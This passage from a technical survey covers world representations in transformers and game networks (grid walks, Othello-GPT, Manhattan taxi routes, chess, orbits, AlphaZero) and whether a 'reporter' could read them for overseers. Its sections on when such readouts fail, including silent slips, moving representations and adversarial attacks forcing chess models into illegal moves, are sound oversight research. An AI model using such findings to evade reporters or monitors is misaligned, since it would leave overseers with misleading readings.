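A harder task gave the models a walk followed by pairs of words that illustrated a rule, such as "move two squares down". The models then had to apply the rule to a new word. They answered correctly about 40 per cent of the time on the 4 × 4 grid. For one-step rules, picking a random neighbour from the walk would be right about a third of the time on a grid and about half the time on a line.

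Accuracy was usually much higher when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, and above 75 per cent for some models on the 4 × 4 grid, so the models probably didn't fail just because they couldn't learn the rule from examples. Another measurement suggests that the map did not carry over from the walk to the examples, where the model needed it. When words from the walk appeared again in the examples, their activations matched the grid less well than they had during the walk.

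Lepori and colleagues also tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a smaller version of each, all of which write out their reasoning before they answer. Some did fairly well when the words lay along a line, but accuracy fell sharply when the words lay on a grid. The two Gemini models answered almost perfectly when given the coordinates. Their activations are not public, so it is unclear whether they had an unused map or no accurate map. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

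### When the representation moves

Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, got models to use the map more by adding up to 32 complete demonstrations before the final walk and question. Each demonstration had its own walk, examples and answers, and used the same layout as the final question but with different words on the squares. Lepori and colleagues had already tried adding demonstrations without success, but they used at most three and kept every word in the same place.

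As the number of demonstrations grew, three Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters became more accurate on all five of the layouts tested. One might expect that the models were building better maps. To check, Matsutani and colleagues trained a linear probe that turns the activations for each word into a point z, usually in two dimensions. The probe then estimates the probability that words u and v are neighbours from the distance between their points:

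p = σ(β − ‖z_u − z_v‖²)

The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a learned constant. When the researchers trained a new probe for each number of demonstrations, from 0 to 32, the probes distinguished neighbours from other pairs about equally well.

The map's location changed. A probe trained on prompts with demonstrations failed on prompts without them. More generally, a probe did worse the more the number of demonstrations differed between training and testing. The average activation also shifted, in a direction almost at right angles to the plane of the map. That shift can't explain the failure, because moving every word's point by the same amount leaves the distances between them unchanged. The plane must have turned, and its overlap with the original plane did fall as the researchers added demonstrations.

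To test whether the models used the map, they removed the differences between words within its plane, then trained a new probe to find what was left, and repeated the process 20 times. As a control, they made changes of the same size in random directions. Erasing the map lowered the probability of the correct answer more than the control did, and the difference was greater when the prompt included demonstrations. However, the models only partly rely on the map. Demonstrations also help in other ways, such as by teaching a model to rule out some candidate answers.

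This would be a serious problem for a reporter that reads fixed directions. If someone trained such a reporter on prompts without demonstrations, where the model makes little use of the map, and then used it on prompts with many, its accuracy would fall even though the model had begun to rely on the map more. People might then wrongly conclude that the model had lost track of the map.

Retraining the reporter for each context would solve the problem for grids, where the correct answers are known. For ELK, people could only retrain it on facts they can check in the new context and hope that the representations of the other facts have moved in the same way. The rotation between Othello and Iago is an encouraging example of a whole representation moving together, although the researchers needed matching positions from both games to find it. The plane of the map also moved less with each further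 increase in the number of demonstrations, so a reporter trained on long and varied prompts may be more reliable than one trained on short ones.

### Rules of thumb and board patterns

Othello-GPT can't work out the board by beginning with the starting position and applying the moves one by one, because a game can have 60 moves and the network has only 8 layers. It also can't simply update the finished board from the previous move, because attention in any layer can read only what the layers below have computed at earlier moves, and the finished board isn't available until later layers.

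Lin and colleagues (2024) concluded that the network probably relies on many separate rules of thumb, or a "bag of heuristics", though they could not rule out that it also contains a single concise algorithm. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one of these rules. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, a particular neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the opponent of whoever moves next. This is a reasonable guess, since the move may well have captured the discs in between. But the neuron's output doesn't depend on who owned those discs, so it is sometimes wrong and later layers have to correct it.

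A reporter can work even if the network computes the board with rules of thumb rather than an elegant algorithm. The probes and edits show that these rules usually produce an accurate board, which the network then uses. But the rules may be suited to the games in the training data. In an unusual game they could produce a wrong board, and even a direct translator would report it.

Singh and colleagues automated the search for neurons that follow rules. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts its activation from up to four yes-or-no questions about the states of squares, the latest move and the discs it flipped. In layer 5 (counting the first layer as 0), the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in activation for each of 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Many of these neurons detect patterns that make a move legal. For example, a neuron may respond when a square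 is empty, the next square on a diagonal holds an opponent's disc, and the one after that holds the player's own.

The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced whole sets of these neurons with the corresponding decision trees. Its accuracy dropped sharply when they instead removed the neurons or fixed them at their average values, especially for neurons in layers 5 and 6.

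They also switched off only the neurons that detect one particular pattern, such as a diagonal that makes H3 legal. For squares outside the central 4 × 4 area, this cut the move's probability to less than a tenth of its original value in 34 per cent of the positions where that pattern made the move legal, but in only 8 per cent of those where a different pattern did. The neurons evidently do what the trees describe. But in most positions the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, so the network must have other ways of detecting that it is legal. The trees also leave out some circuits that carry changes of ownership from one turn to the next and do not follow simple rules.

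### Tracking changes without stepping through them

Transformers can also track a changing situation more systematically. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to give the order of a set of objects after each shuffle in a series. With at least five objects, many other tracking problems can be translated into this task, including simulating any machine with a fixed number of states.

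The researchers used patching to find out how the models did this. They ran a model on a list of shuffles, then ran it again with the first shuffle changed. Next, they copied activations from the first run into the second, covering every position up to a chosen point in one layer, and measured how far the original answer returned:

share restored = (D_patched − D_changed) / (D_original − D_changed)

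D is the difference between the log-probabilities of the original answer and the changed one. A score near 1 means that the copied activations carried the information the model needed about the first shuffle. The distance this information had travelled along the list roughly doubled with each layer, whereas it would have grown by one position per layer if the model applied the shuffles one by one.

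We would expect this if the model combines neighbouring shuffles first. After one layer, the position of the eighth shuffle holds the combined effect of shuffles 7 and 8. After two layers it holds the effect of shuffles 5 to 8, and after three layers the effect of all eight. A list of 32 shuffles needs only five layers. Li, Guo and Andreas call this the associative algorithm, because it relies on being able to group the shuffles in any way without changing the result.

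Some models learned a variant that starts with a shortcut. Any shuffle is equivalent to either an even or an odd number of swaps. The model first combines this information across the shuffles to determine whether the final order is an even or odd number of swaps from the starting order, which rules out half of the possible answers. It then works out the rest much as before. Which method a model learns depends largely on chance, and the variant can be less reliable on long lists. The researchers found no evidence of step-by-step simulation.

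A reporter for such a model would have to account for the length of the history. Until the last combining step, the activations at the latest position encode the effect of the most recent shuffles, not yet the order of the objects. A probe on the third layer could read the order after 8 shuffles but not after 16, so a reporter tested on short histories might fail on longer ones. These models were trained on the shuffling task itself, and a general-purpose model reading a story may work differently. The box experiments with CodeLlama suggest that such a model often works out only the part of the state that a question calls for, and only once the question comes up.

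### From the board to the move

Othello-GPT seems to work out the board in one stage and use it to find legal moves in another. Singh and colleagues place the first stage mainly in layers 0 to 4 and the second in layers 5 and 6. Their decision trees worked about as well with probe readings of the network's internal board as with the true board. Together with the edits, this is good evidence that the later neurons take this internal board as their input.

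The two stages overlap, however. An edit has to cover several layers, which would be unnecessary if the network computed the board in one layer and did not update it afterward. Late in a game, the network may also select its move by a shortcut, so an accurate readout of the board would not always explain the move.

The separation is less clear in the chess and grid experiments. Edits to the chess networks usually worked but disturbed other pieces. The grid models had a readable map, but without demonstrations, the part of the computation that produced the answer made little use of it.

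Othello-GPT is also an unusually favourable case because it only has to predict random legal moves, and the board determines which moves are legal. A network that plays to win must also choose the best legal move, and the squares that determine legality also affect that choice. Even in the network that only imitated champions, Li and colleagues found that each predicted move depended on squares all over the board, which makes it much harder to separate the estimate of the position from the choice of a move.

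## Behavioural tests of whether the learned model is coherent

### Two routes to the same state

Probes and edits examine one fact at a time, such as who owns a disc, so they can miss inconsistencies in how a network treats its environment as a whole. Behavioural tests instead check which continuations the network accepts after different histories, without examining its activations.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) bases a test of coherence on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which applies to systems with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. If no two states are duplicates, two histories lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations are legal after both.

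A lift in a building with four floors starts on floor 1, and each move takes it up or down by one floor. The histories "up" and "up, down, up" both leave it on floor 2, so they allow the same continuations. The history "up, up" leaves it on floor 3. The next move can be up or down from either floor, so a test of the next move alone can't tell floors 2 and 3 apart. A test of two moves can, because the lift can go down twice from floor 3 but not from floor 2.

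Vafa and colleagues call the shortest continuations that are legal from one state but not from another the boundary between them. They use it to define two tests:

- Compression takes two histories that lead to the same state. The model passes if it accepts the same continuations after both.
- Distinction takes two histories that lead to different states. Recall is the share of the true boundary that the model accepts after the first history and rejects after the second. Precision is the share of the model's own boundary that is legal from the first state but not from the second.

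A model of the lift that always accepts every move passes the compression test, but its distinction recall is zero because it never rejects anything. Another model might count only the ups. It correctly accepts two more ups after "up" and rejects them after "up, up". But it places the lift on floor 3 after "up, down, up", so it wrongly rejects two more ups there and fails the compression test.

A model can score well on a test of whether its next move is legal without any information about the board. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect 4 with 1,000 rows, in which players may drop a disc into any column that isn't full. A model that picks a column at random would make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of states.

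A language model gives every token some probability, so the researchers count a continuation as accepted if each of its tokens has a probability above a threshold, usually 1 per cent. For each compression pair, they sample 30 complete continuations after the first history and check whether the model also accepts them after the second. The pair fails if even one token falls below the threshold, which makes the test strict, especially when continuations are long.

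### Taxi rides through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to transformers trained on routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan. Each training sequence gives a start, a destination and a list of compass directions, such as "N NW NE E". The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One model learned from shortest paths, another from shortest paths on maps with randomly altered street lengths (to imitate traffic), and a third from random walks.

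On new pairs of start and destination, 96 to 99 per cent of the models' routes were valid, and 97 per cent of the first model's routes were the shortest possible. A linear probe could usually read the taxi's current intersection from the last layer.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Intersection read by probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
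| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Altered shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model told different states apart almost perfectly, but it failed half of the compression tests. It passed all of them when the researchers checked continuations of only one token.

The researchers also reconstructed the map implied by each model's routes between 6,400 pairs of places. They used real streets wherever possible and added a false one only when the model took a turn that doesn't exist. Even so, the map for the random-walk model contained streets with impossible orientations, such as one labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have to be flyovers. Occasional random errors would not produce such a map, because when the researchers corrupted true routes at the model's own error rate,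 the reconstruction stayed much closer to the real map of Manhattan.

The final test forced detours by replacing some of a model's turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest. Replacing 1 per cent of turns reduced the shortest-path model's share of valid routes from 99 to 66 per cent. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 51 per cent of the time with 75 per cent of its turns replaced.

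### Othello games and seating puzzles

On the same tests, the version of Othello-GPT trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression, 0.99 for distinction precision and 1.00 for distinction recall. The version trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27 respectively.

The threshold may explain some of this difference. Champions avoid bad moves, so a network that imitates them may give many legal moves a probability below 1 per cent, which the test counts as rejecting them. If the order of earlier moves hints at how the players will continue, the network could fail the compression test even if it tracks the board correctly.

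The detour results are harder to reconcile with a coherent world model. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1 per cent of the championship network's moves with random legal ones, the share of games it completed legally fell from 100 to 66 per cent. When they replaced 10 per cent, it fell to 5 per cent. The network trained on random play completed at least 96 per cent of its games legally at every detour rate. It had also trained on far more games, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of more varied play from that of more data.

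Vafa and colleagues also gave general-purpose language models puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues determined the seating. But its compression score was only 0.21 when it had to judge whether a further statement was consistent with each of two equivalent sets of clues. All the models in this experiment date from 2024 or earlier.

### An accurate map inside the taxi model

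Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the random-walk taxi model and found an accurate map of Manhattan. They represented each intersection as a direction, which they found by averaging the model's activations over many visits and subtracting the overall average. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, comparing new activations with the averages at layer 18 of 48 located the taxi correctly at least 90 per cent of the time.

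They then tested whether the model uses this code. They chose pairs of intersections that were each one move from the destination but required different moves to reach it. With the taxi at the first intersection, they subtracted that intersection's direction from the activations and added the second's. In 93 per cent of 200 scenes, the model made the move that reaches the destination from the second intersection. It did so in 8 per cent of scenes when they used the directions of random intersections, and never without an edit.

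The activations also encode the streets. Beckmann and colleagues added an intersection's direction to a neutral set of activations, gave the model a move, and measured which intersection's direction grew most. For 76.6 per cent of 8,934 streets, the direction that grew most was that of the intersection at the other end. Linear probes, one for each compass direction, predicted the next intersection with 89.2 per cent accuracy from intersections left out of their training.

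Unlike the language models in the box task, this model keeps a running record of location. On rides of 27 to 34 moves, removing position information from the earlier tokens reduced the accuracy of the decoded location from 99.8 to 14.8 per cent, while removing information about the earlier turns reduced it only to 99.0 per cent.

The model also represents the taxi's location largely separately from its choice of where to go. The location representation favours legal turns, while another part of the activations, which Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, encodes the direction of the destination. When they removed the compass, more than 99 per cent of moves remained legal, but the model reached the most distant destinations only 23 per cent of the time, down from 94 per cent. A reporter could therefore read the taxi's location without reading where the model is about to send it. This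 is harder in a game where the same squares determine both the position and the best move.

### How a model with a good map takes an illegal turn

The directions for 4,516 intersections lie mostly within 244 of the residual stream's 1,600 dimensions, so they overlap. The overlap does little harm when the signal for the true intersection is strong, but as that signal weakens, the directions for other intersections can interfere and promote turns that are legal at those intersections but not at the taxi's actual location.

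Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions, an arrangement that Beckmann and colleagues call affordance packing. If the model confuses two such intersections, its next turn is usually still legal, and it can then use its record of recent positions to correct the mistake.

The map reconstruction used unusually difficult rides, with start and destination typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training. Because the model imitates random walks, it wanders and may still be far from the destination late in the ride. States with at least 60 moves taken and 20 still to go made up 0.1 per cent of ordinary rides and 5.4 per cent of the test rides, but accounted for 57 per cent of the rides that ended in an illegal turn. The true signal weakened sharply in these states.

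Beckmann and colleagues sorted the illegal turns by what the activations contained just before each one. They then removed the interference and measured how much the probability of an illegal turn fell.

| Type of failure | Share of illegal turns | Strongest location code | Fall in illegal probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent slip | 24% | The true intersection | 90% |
| Fatal slip | 25% | A wrong intersection with a similar code | 80% |
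| Full corruption | 29% | A wrong intersection with an unrelated code | 63% |
| Giving up (a signal to stop is active) | 16% | Either | 74% |

In a silent slip, the internal state is right but the behaviour is wrong, so a reporter that returned the strongest location code would give the correct intersection even as the model took an impossible turn. In fatal slips and full corruption, which together make up more than half of the illegal turns, the reporter would return the wrong intersection. The taxi's location can be read with 99 per cent accuracy on average over all the test rides, but the readout is much less reliable when the model fails, which is when overseers would most want an independent reading.

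The explanation also covers detours. A single forced turn disrupted the location code no more than a turn the model chose. Repeated forced turns pushed the taxi far from its destination along very unlikely routes, and the location code weakened on those routes.

For the compression test, Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection with the same destination. They could decode the correct intersection at the end of both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs whose continuations failed the test. The model had therefore located the taxi correctly after both routes, and the failures arose later, as the continuations entered the same difficult conditions.

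To check this, they kept 60 pairs of 12-move routes fixed and changed only the destination. The compression score was 0.983 when the destination was 1 to 4 moves away. It fell to 0.167 when the destination was at least 61 moves away, and illegal turns were about 150 times as frequent. Yet the right intersection could be decoded from both routes in 99.8 per cent of all cases. A low compression score for this model therefore doesn't mean that it has misrepresented where the two routes end.

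### What the reanalysis leaves standing

Beckmann and colleagues respond to the claim that the random-walk model has an incoherent map. The behavioural failures are real, and interference at a single layer does not explain all of them. When the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct location at layer 11 after every move, the compression score rose from 0.524 to 0.691 and the success rate under detours rose from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent. Both are still far from perfect, perhaps because this edit adds to the true signal without removing the noise.

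The criticism of the shortest-path models also holds up in the same reanalysis. Only 12.7 per cent of intersections were reliably decodable in the model trained on shortest paths, and 17.1 per cent in the one trained on altered shortest paths. These decoding rates are hard to reconcile with the original probes, which located the taxi about nine times out of ten. The original probes were trained classifiers, whereas Beckmann and colleagues compared activations with averages, which may explain part of the gap. Edits to the taxi's position also usually failed, although both models had a goal compass.

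A model trained on shortest paths can often succeed by heading towards the destination, so it needs a less detailed map. A random walk can reach any place from any direction, so the exact location matters more. Behavioural and internal tests both show a better map in the model trained on random walks, which suggests that varied training data matters a great deal. The Othello network trained on championship games might have a similar weakness, but the taxi reanalysis did not cover it.

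### Training a transformer to keep a compact state

Ordinary training does not require a transformer to summarise the past, because it can always look back at earlier tokens. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, add a training objective that encourages a summary. A small extra network f receives the transformer's final-layer vector h_t and the next token x_(t+1), and predicts the transformer's next vector:

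ĥ_(t+1) = f(h_t, x_(t+1))

The transformer and the extra network learn together, and the transformer can then run without the extra network.

Teoh and colleagues prove that if h_t gives the right probabilities for the next token, and f predicts the next vector correctly, then h_t must be a belief state, meaning it contains everything in the history that helps predict the future. For example, in the repeating cycle of a 0, a 1 and a random bit, the histories 01 and 10 cannot share a vector. If they did, f would give them the same vector after another 0, even though the correct predictions then differ.

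The theorem guarantees that the vector contains enough information. A vector that stored the whole history would also satisfy the theorem, so two histories leading to the same state need not have the same vector. Whether there is pressure towards a compact state therefore has to be tested.

The researchers trained several transformers on the taxi random walks, using six passes through the data instead of the 2024 study's one.

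| Training objective | Compression | Effective dimensions used | Valid routes with 75% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 0.65 | 160.1 | 85% |
| Several future tokens | 0.64 | 57.7 | 95% |
| Next token and next vector | 0.71 | 52.7 | 95% |

Predicting the next vector gave the best compression score, but predicting several future tokens was nearly as good on the other two measures. Beckmann and colleagues found that, in smaller models, the new objective raised the street probes' accuracy from 81.9 to 94.8 per cent but the compression score only from 0.523 to 0.556.

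This method is useful for a reporter because the state has a known location, the final-layer vector. In the small networks trained on hidden Markov models, by contrast, part of the belief state was spread across layers. The extra network resembles the predictor in the SmartVault, because it takes a state and an action and returns the next state. But it predicts the transformer's own vectors, so someone must still work out what those vectors mean.

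### Learning new tasks from old orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test what a model learns when it is fine-tuned on a new task. To apply their method to the lift, we would give each floor a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the model on a few histories, each paired with the label of its final floor. We would then see how it labelled other histories, and repeat the whole process with many different labellings of the floors. If the model had organised its experience by floor, it would give matching labels to histories that end on the same floor, but not consistently to histories that end on different floors.

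The test gives a model one score for treating move histories that lead to the same board alike, and another for separating different boards. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. On random Othello games, a transformer trained to predict moves and then fine-tuned on new tasks scored 0.70 on the first measure and 0.62 on the second. A transformer fine-tuned in the same way without the earlier Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict moves therefore had not made the model rely more on the board when it learned new tasks. The models trained on Othello tended to treat different boards alike if they had the same legal next moves.

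Affordance packing might explain this. If a model represents states with the same legal moves similarly, a label it learns for one state will tend to spread to the others, even when a probe trained on enough data can tell them apart. The model could therefore fail this test despite containing an accurate map.

The best-known result comes from a 109-million-parameter transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted later positions with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet, using the true force at 1 per cent of the points in our own solar system, but it predicted the force poorly at other points.

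They also fine-tuned the model on 10,000 solar systems and searched for a formula that matched its predicted forces. Under Newton's law, the force between masses m₁ and m₂ at distance r is proportional to m₁m₂/r². The search instead found a different, meaningless formula for each of five samples, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)). When they gave a simpler model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law. That comparison may be unfair to the transformer, because a light planet's mass barely affects its orbit, so the transformer could learn little about mass from its input. This could explain why the search missed the law across solar systems, but it would not explain poor predictions along a single planet's orbit.

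### Kepler, Newton and the effects of fine-tuning

Two replies from 2026 give different explanations. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues blame the way the original model represented positions. The model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own token with a random initial vector, so neighbouring positions started out unrelated. After training, the best linear readout of a coordinate from these vectors had an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. They argue that without accurate positions, the model could not calculate distances or forces.

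They then trained transformers on exact coordinates, adding noise to the inputs so that the models would learn to recover from small errors. The models' internal representations depended on how many earlier positions they were given. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the shape of the planet's elliptical orbit with an R² of about 0.998 and the force with about 0.9. With only two, the probes recovered the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9). Liu and colleagues call the first kind of model Keplerian, because it fits a curve to the orbit, and the second Newtonian.

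Some of the accuracy for force may come from the floor, because the force in these simulations depends only on the planet's position, which the model receives as input. Even so, the Keplerian model predicted better than the other model over long periods, so a good predictor may represent a situation in terms other than those people ask about. A reporter would have to translate an ellipse into a force, much as one for Othello-GPT must translate "mine" into "black".

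Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the test damages what it is meant to measure. Fine-tuning changes the whole network, so poor force predictions afterwards don't show that the original activations lacked information about the force. When they repeated the orbit experiment, fine-tuning altered the later layers most. The network stopped using quantities that change during an orbit, such as speed and distance, and relied on constants such as mass. Linear probes on the unchanged network recovered the inverse-square pattern of the force in unfamiliar solar systems with a correlation above 0.90, compared with about 0.05 after fine-tuning.

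The two replies differ on whether a transformer trained in the original way represents forces. Liu and colleagues examined the vectors for the position tokens, but later layers could still combine many rough positions into a better estimate. Neither reply disputes that fine-tuning on a few examples failed to produce Newton's law. This matters for ELK because one obvious way to build a reporter is to fine-tune the predictor to answer questions. If fine-tuning can erase the relevant knowledge, keeping the predictor fixed and training a separate readout would be safer.

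### Forcing chess models into illegal moves

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, look for histories that make a chess model fail. They call a model sound if its preferred move is legal after every legal history, so one counterexample proves it unsound. This test avoids the probability threshold that complicates the compression and distinction scores.

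Researchers trained 24 transformers with 86 million parameters on random chess games, human games and games by Stockfish. On ordinary test games, the models trained on the largest datasets made legal predictions at least 99.75 per cent of the time. An adversary then played White against each model from 1,000 openings, always choosing the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to an illegal reply.

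None of the 24 models was sound, and the attack forced an illegal move in nearly every game against most of them. One of the most resistant, trained on 16 million human games, made an illegal move in about 39 per cent of games, and in 86 per cent when the games began with 60 random moves instead of a familiar opening. As with the taxi model, performance depended partly on how close the games stayed to the training data.

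Balogh and Jelasity also trained linear probes to read the board from the last layer. An adversary that tried to make the probe's board as inaccurate as possible was much weaker. It caused the same human-game model to make an illegal move in about 6 per cent of games, compared with 29 per cent when the model simply chose White's moves too.

When this weaker attack succeeded, the probe's board was often right. For models trained on the three largest datasets, only 2 to 19 per cent of the illegal moves were legal on the board the probe read. Someone could have caught the others by checking them against that board. The taxi model's silent slips follow the same pattern, although Beckmann and colleagues did not study chess, and interference may not be the cause here.

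Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board found by the probe has little causal role in most of their models. They also found that changes to improve the probe's reading were almost at right angles to changes to improve the predicted move. But two random directions in 768 dimensions are usually almost at right angles too. The last layer is also a poor place to test for a causal role, because the network may already have used the board in earlier layers to work out its move. Karvonen's edits to similar chess networks did change their moves, so the board in the middle layers may affect the move even if the copy in the last layer does not.

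## Concepts and learned dynamics in AlphaZero and MuZero

### A supplied simulator and a learned judgement

DeepMind introduced AlphaZero in 2017. Unlike the transformers trained on lists of chess and Othello moves, which had to infer the board position, AlphaZero receives the position as input and is trained to win. It became superhuman at chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by training only on games against itself.

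McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, describe its two parts, a neural network and a tree search. The network takes a position z and computes two outputs:

p, v = f(z)

Here p gives a probability for each possible move, and v is the expected result of the game. For chess, z is a stack of 119 grids of 8 × 8 numbers. Most of the grids mark where each kind of piece stood in the last eight positions, and others hold details such as castling rights. The input passes through 20 layers, each with 16,384 activations, before the network computes p and v.

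AlphaZero chooses each move by running many simulations, 800 per move during training. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows a promising line of moves until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the search uses the result to update its estimates for every move along the line. After the simulations, AlphaZero usually plays the move that the search tried most often. Training then adjusts the network so that p is closer to how often the search tried each move and v is closer to the results of the games.

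When AlphaZero's search tries a move, ordinary code containing the exact rules works out the next position. AlphaZero therefore has a predictor, but its designers supplied it, and anyone can query it without a reporter. The network learns which positions are good and which moves are worth searching, so AlphaZero needs only a narrow search. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while the conventional program Stockfish examined 70 million.

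The latent knowledge in AlphaZero differs from the knowledge in the SmartVault because people can see every fact about the current position but may not know what follows from it.

### Human concepts in the chess network

McGrath and colleagues tested whether AlphaZero's network represents the concepts that people use to judge positions. They defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. Many came from Stockfish 8's evaluation code, which combines scores for features such as material, mobility, king safety and threats into a total. They wrote 116 more, covering features such as forks, pins and pawn structure, and calculated the concepts' values for positions from 100,000 human games.

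For each concept, they trained linear probes on every layer and at many points in training. For concepts with a continuous range of values, a probe with weights w and constant b minimised:

(1/N) Σₙ (w·zₙ + b − cₙ)² + λ(‖w‖₁ + |b|)

Here zₙ contains the activations for position n, and cₙ is the true value of the concept. The second term penalises large weights, which pushes most of them to zero, so the probe uses only a small share of the activations. As controls, the researchers trained probes on the raw input and probes to predict random numbers.

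Many concepts were easier to read from the network than from the input. Stockfish's total score had an R² above 0.75 after ten layers, once the network had completed 64,000 of its million training steps. Probes could also tell whether a player could capture the opponent's queen and whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move. Their accuracy on checkmate threats rose from layer to layer. The network therefore seems to look at least one move ahead by itself, although the search could have done this for it. (Other researchers have looked for longer look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source version of AlphaZero.)

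Some concepts, including the overall threat score and the difference in the number of pieces, became readable in the early layers and then less readable in later ones. The network may use this information in an intermediate calculation and then discard it, or re-encode it in a form that a linear probe can't read. In either case, a reporter attached to the last layer would not detect it.

The probes failed on some concepts, mostly ones involving pawns, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop. Since there are more pawns than any other type of piece, information about them may be spread over more activations than a sparse probe can use. Success on some other concepts was uninformative. For example, probes could read the number of pieces each side has from the input and at every stage of training.

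McGrath and colleagues caution that a probe may detect something that is only correlated with the intended concept. Testing the probe on new positions doesn't rule this out, because the correlation usually holds there too. Changing one concept in a position without changing others is often impossible. If a queen is shielding its king from attack, for example, moving the queen to safety puts the king in check. Editing the activations instead might produce a state that the rest of the network can't process sensibly. The study made no such edits, so its results are correlational.

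The researchers examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score was furthest from the true score. In 12 of these positions, the probe's score was more favourable to White than Stockfish's, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation code can ignore such captures because its search plays out exchanges before using the score. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle of an exchange, so its network has to take the capture into account.

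In these positions, the probe behaved as a direct translator should. Its training labels ignored the capture, but its answers seem to have reflected the network's own evaluation of the position. A likely reason is that the probe was too simple to reproduce Stockfish's rule exactly. McGrath and colleagues consider the case exceptional and suspect that most probe errors are just failures of the probe.

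### Bridges and dead cells in Hex

Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, combined probes for concepts with tests of whether an agent uses them. They studied an AlphaZero-style agent for Hex, a game in which two players take turns filling hexagonal cells and the first to connect two opposite sides of the board wins.

Hex players learn to recognise patterns such as the bridge, in which two pieces of the same colour have two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player can connect the pieces by filling the other. The researchers chose nine such concepts and generated 2,500 boards to probe for each one. As a control, they trained probes on boards whose cells they had rearranged, which kept the information but destroyed the patterns. They also built 100 test boards for each concept. For the patterns that connect pieces, the agent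 could win on these boards only by playing the right reply.

By the end of training, the agent could use all the connecting patterns to win, and probes could find them in its activations, but its behaviour began to improve before the probes' accuracy did. The agent also passed the tests earlier in training when it used its search than when it relied on the network alone. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the search discovered the patterns and that the network learned them as it was trained to match the search's choices. If so, a reporter that read only the network would for a time have lacked information available to the whole program.

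The agent did worse with dead cells, which are empty cells that can't affect the result whichever player fills them. Dead cells were harder to detect with probes than the connecting patterns, and at the end of training the agent still played in them in about a quarter of the tests. Once a game is effectively decided, a wasted move doesn't change the result, so training does little to teach the network to recognise one. A very strong player can therefore represent a fact poorly even when the fact is provable and useful to a person. The study didn't test whether errors in the representation cause errors in play.

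### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

All these probes looked for concepts that people already had. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero's chess network for concepts that people might lack. Their method needs no human labels:

1. Take two versions of AlphaZero, one 75 Elo points stronger than the other, and keep positions where they prefer different moves. These positions probably depend on something that AlphaZero learned late in training.
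2. Run the search on such a position, then compare the line it prefers with lines it rejects. Look for a vector v that scores the preferred line higher at every step.
3. Test whether the concept is teachable. Train an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplify the concept, and check whether it then chooses the final version's moves in other such positions.
4. Test whether the concept is new. Keep it only if one can reconstruct v more accurately from the network's activations on AlphaZero's games than from its activations on human games.

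In the second step, the vector is the solution to an optimisation problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the preferred line and of a rejected one. Minimising the sum of the absolute values of v's entries makes most of the entries zero. If the plan works by preventing something, the inequality reverses.

The teachability test removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates, and the novelty test removed 27.1 per cent of the rest. The novelty test gives only indirect evidence about what people know, since it compares AlphaZero's activations on two sets of games. A concept might be absent from the human games in the sample but familiar to some players.

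Four leading grandmasters (Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave) then took part in a study. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Puzzles per phase | Correct before | Correct after |
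|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 12 | 33% | 58% |
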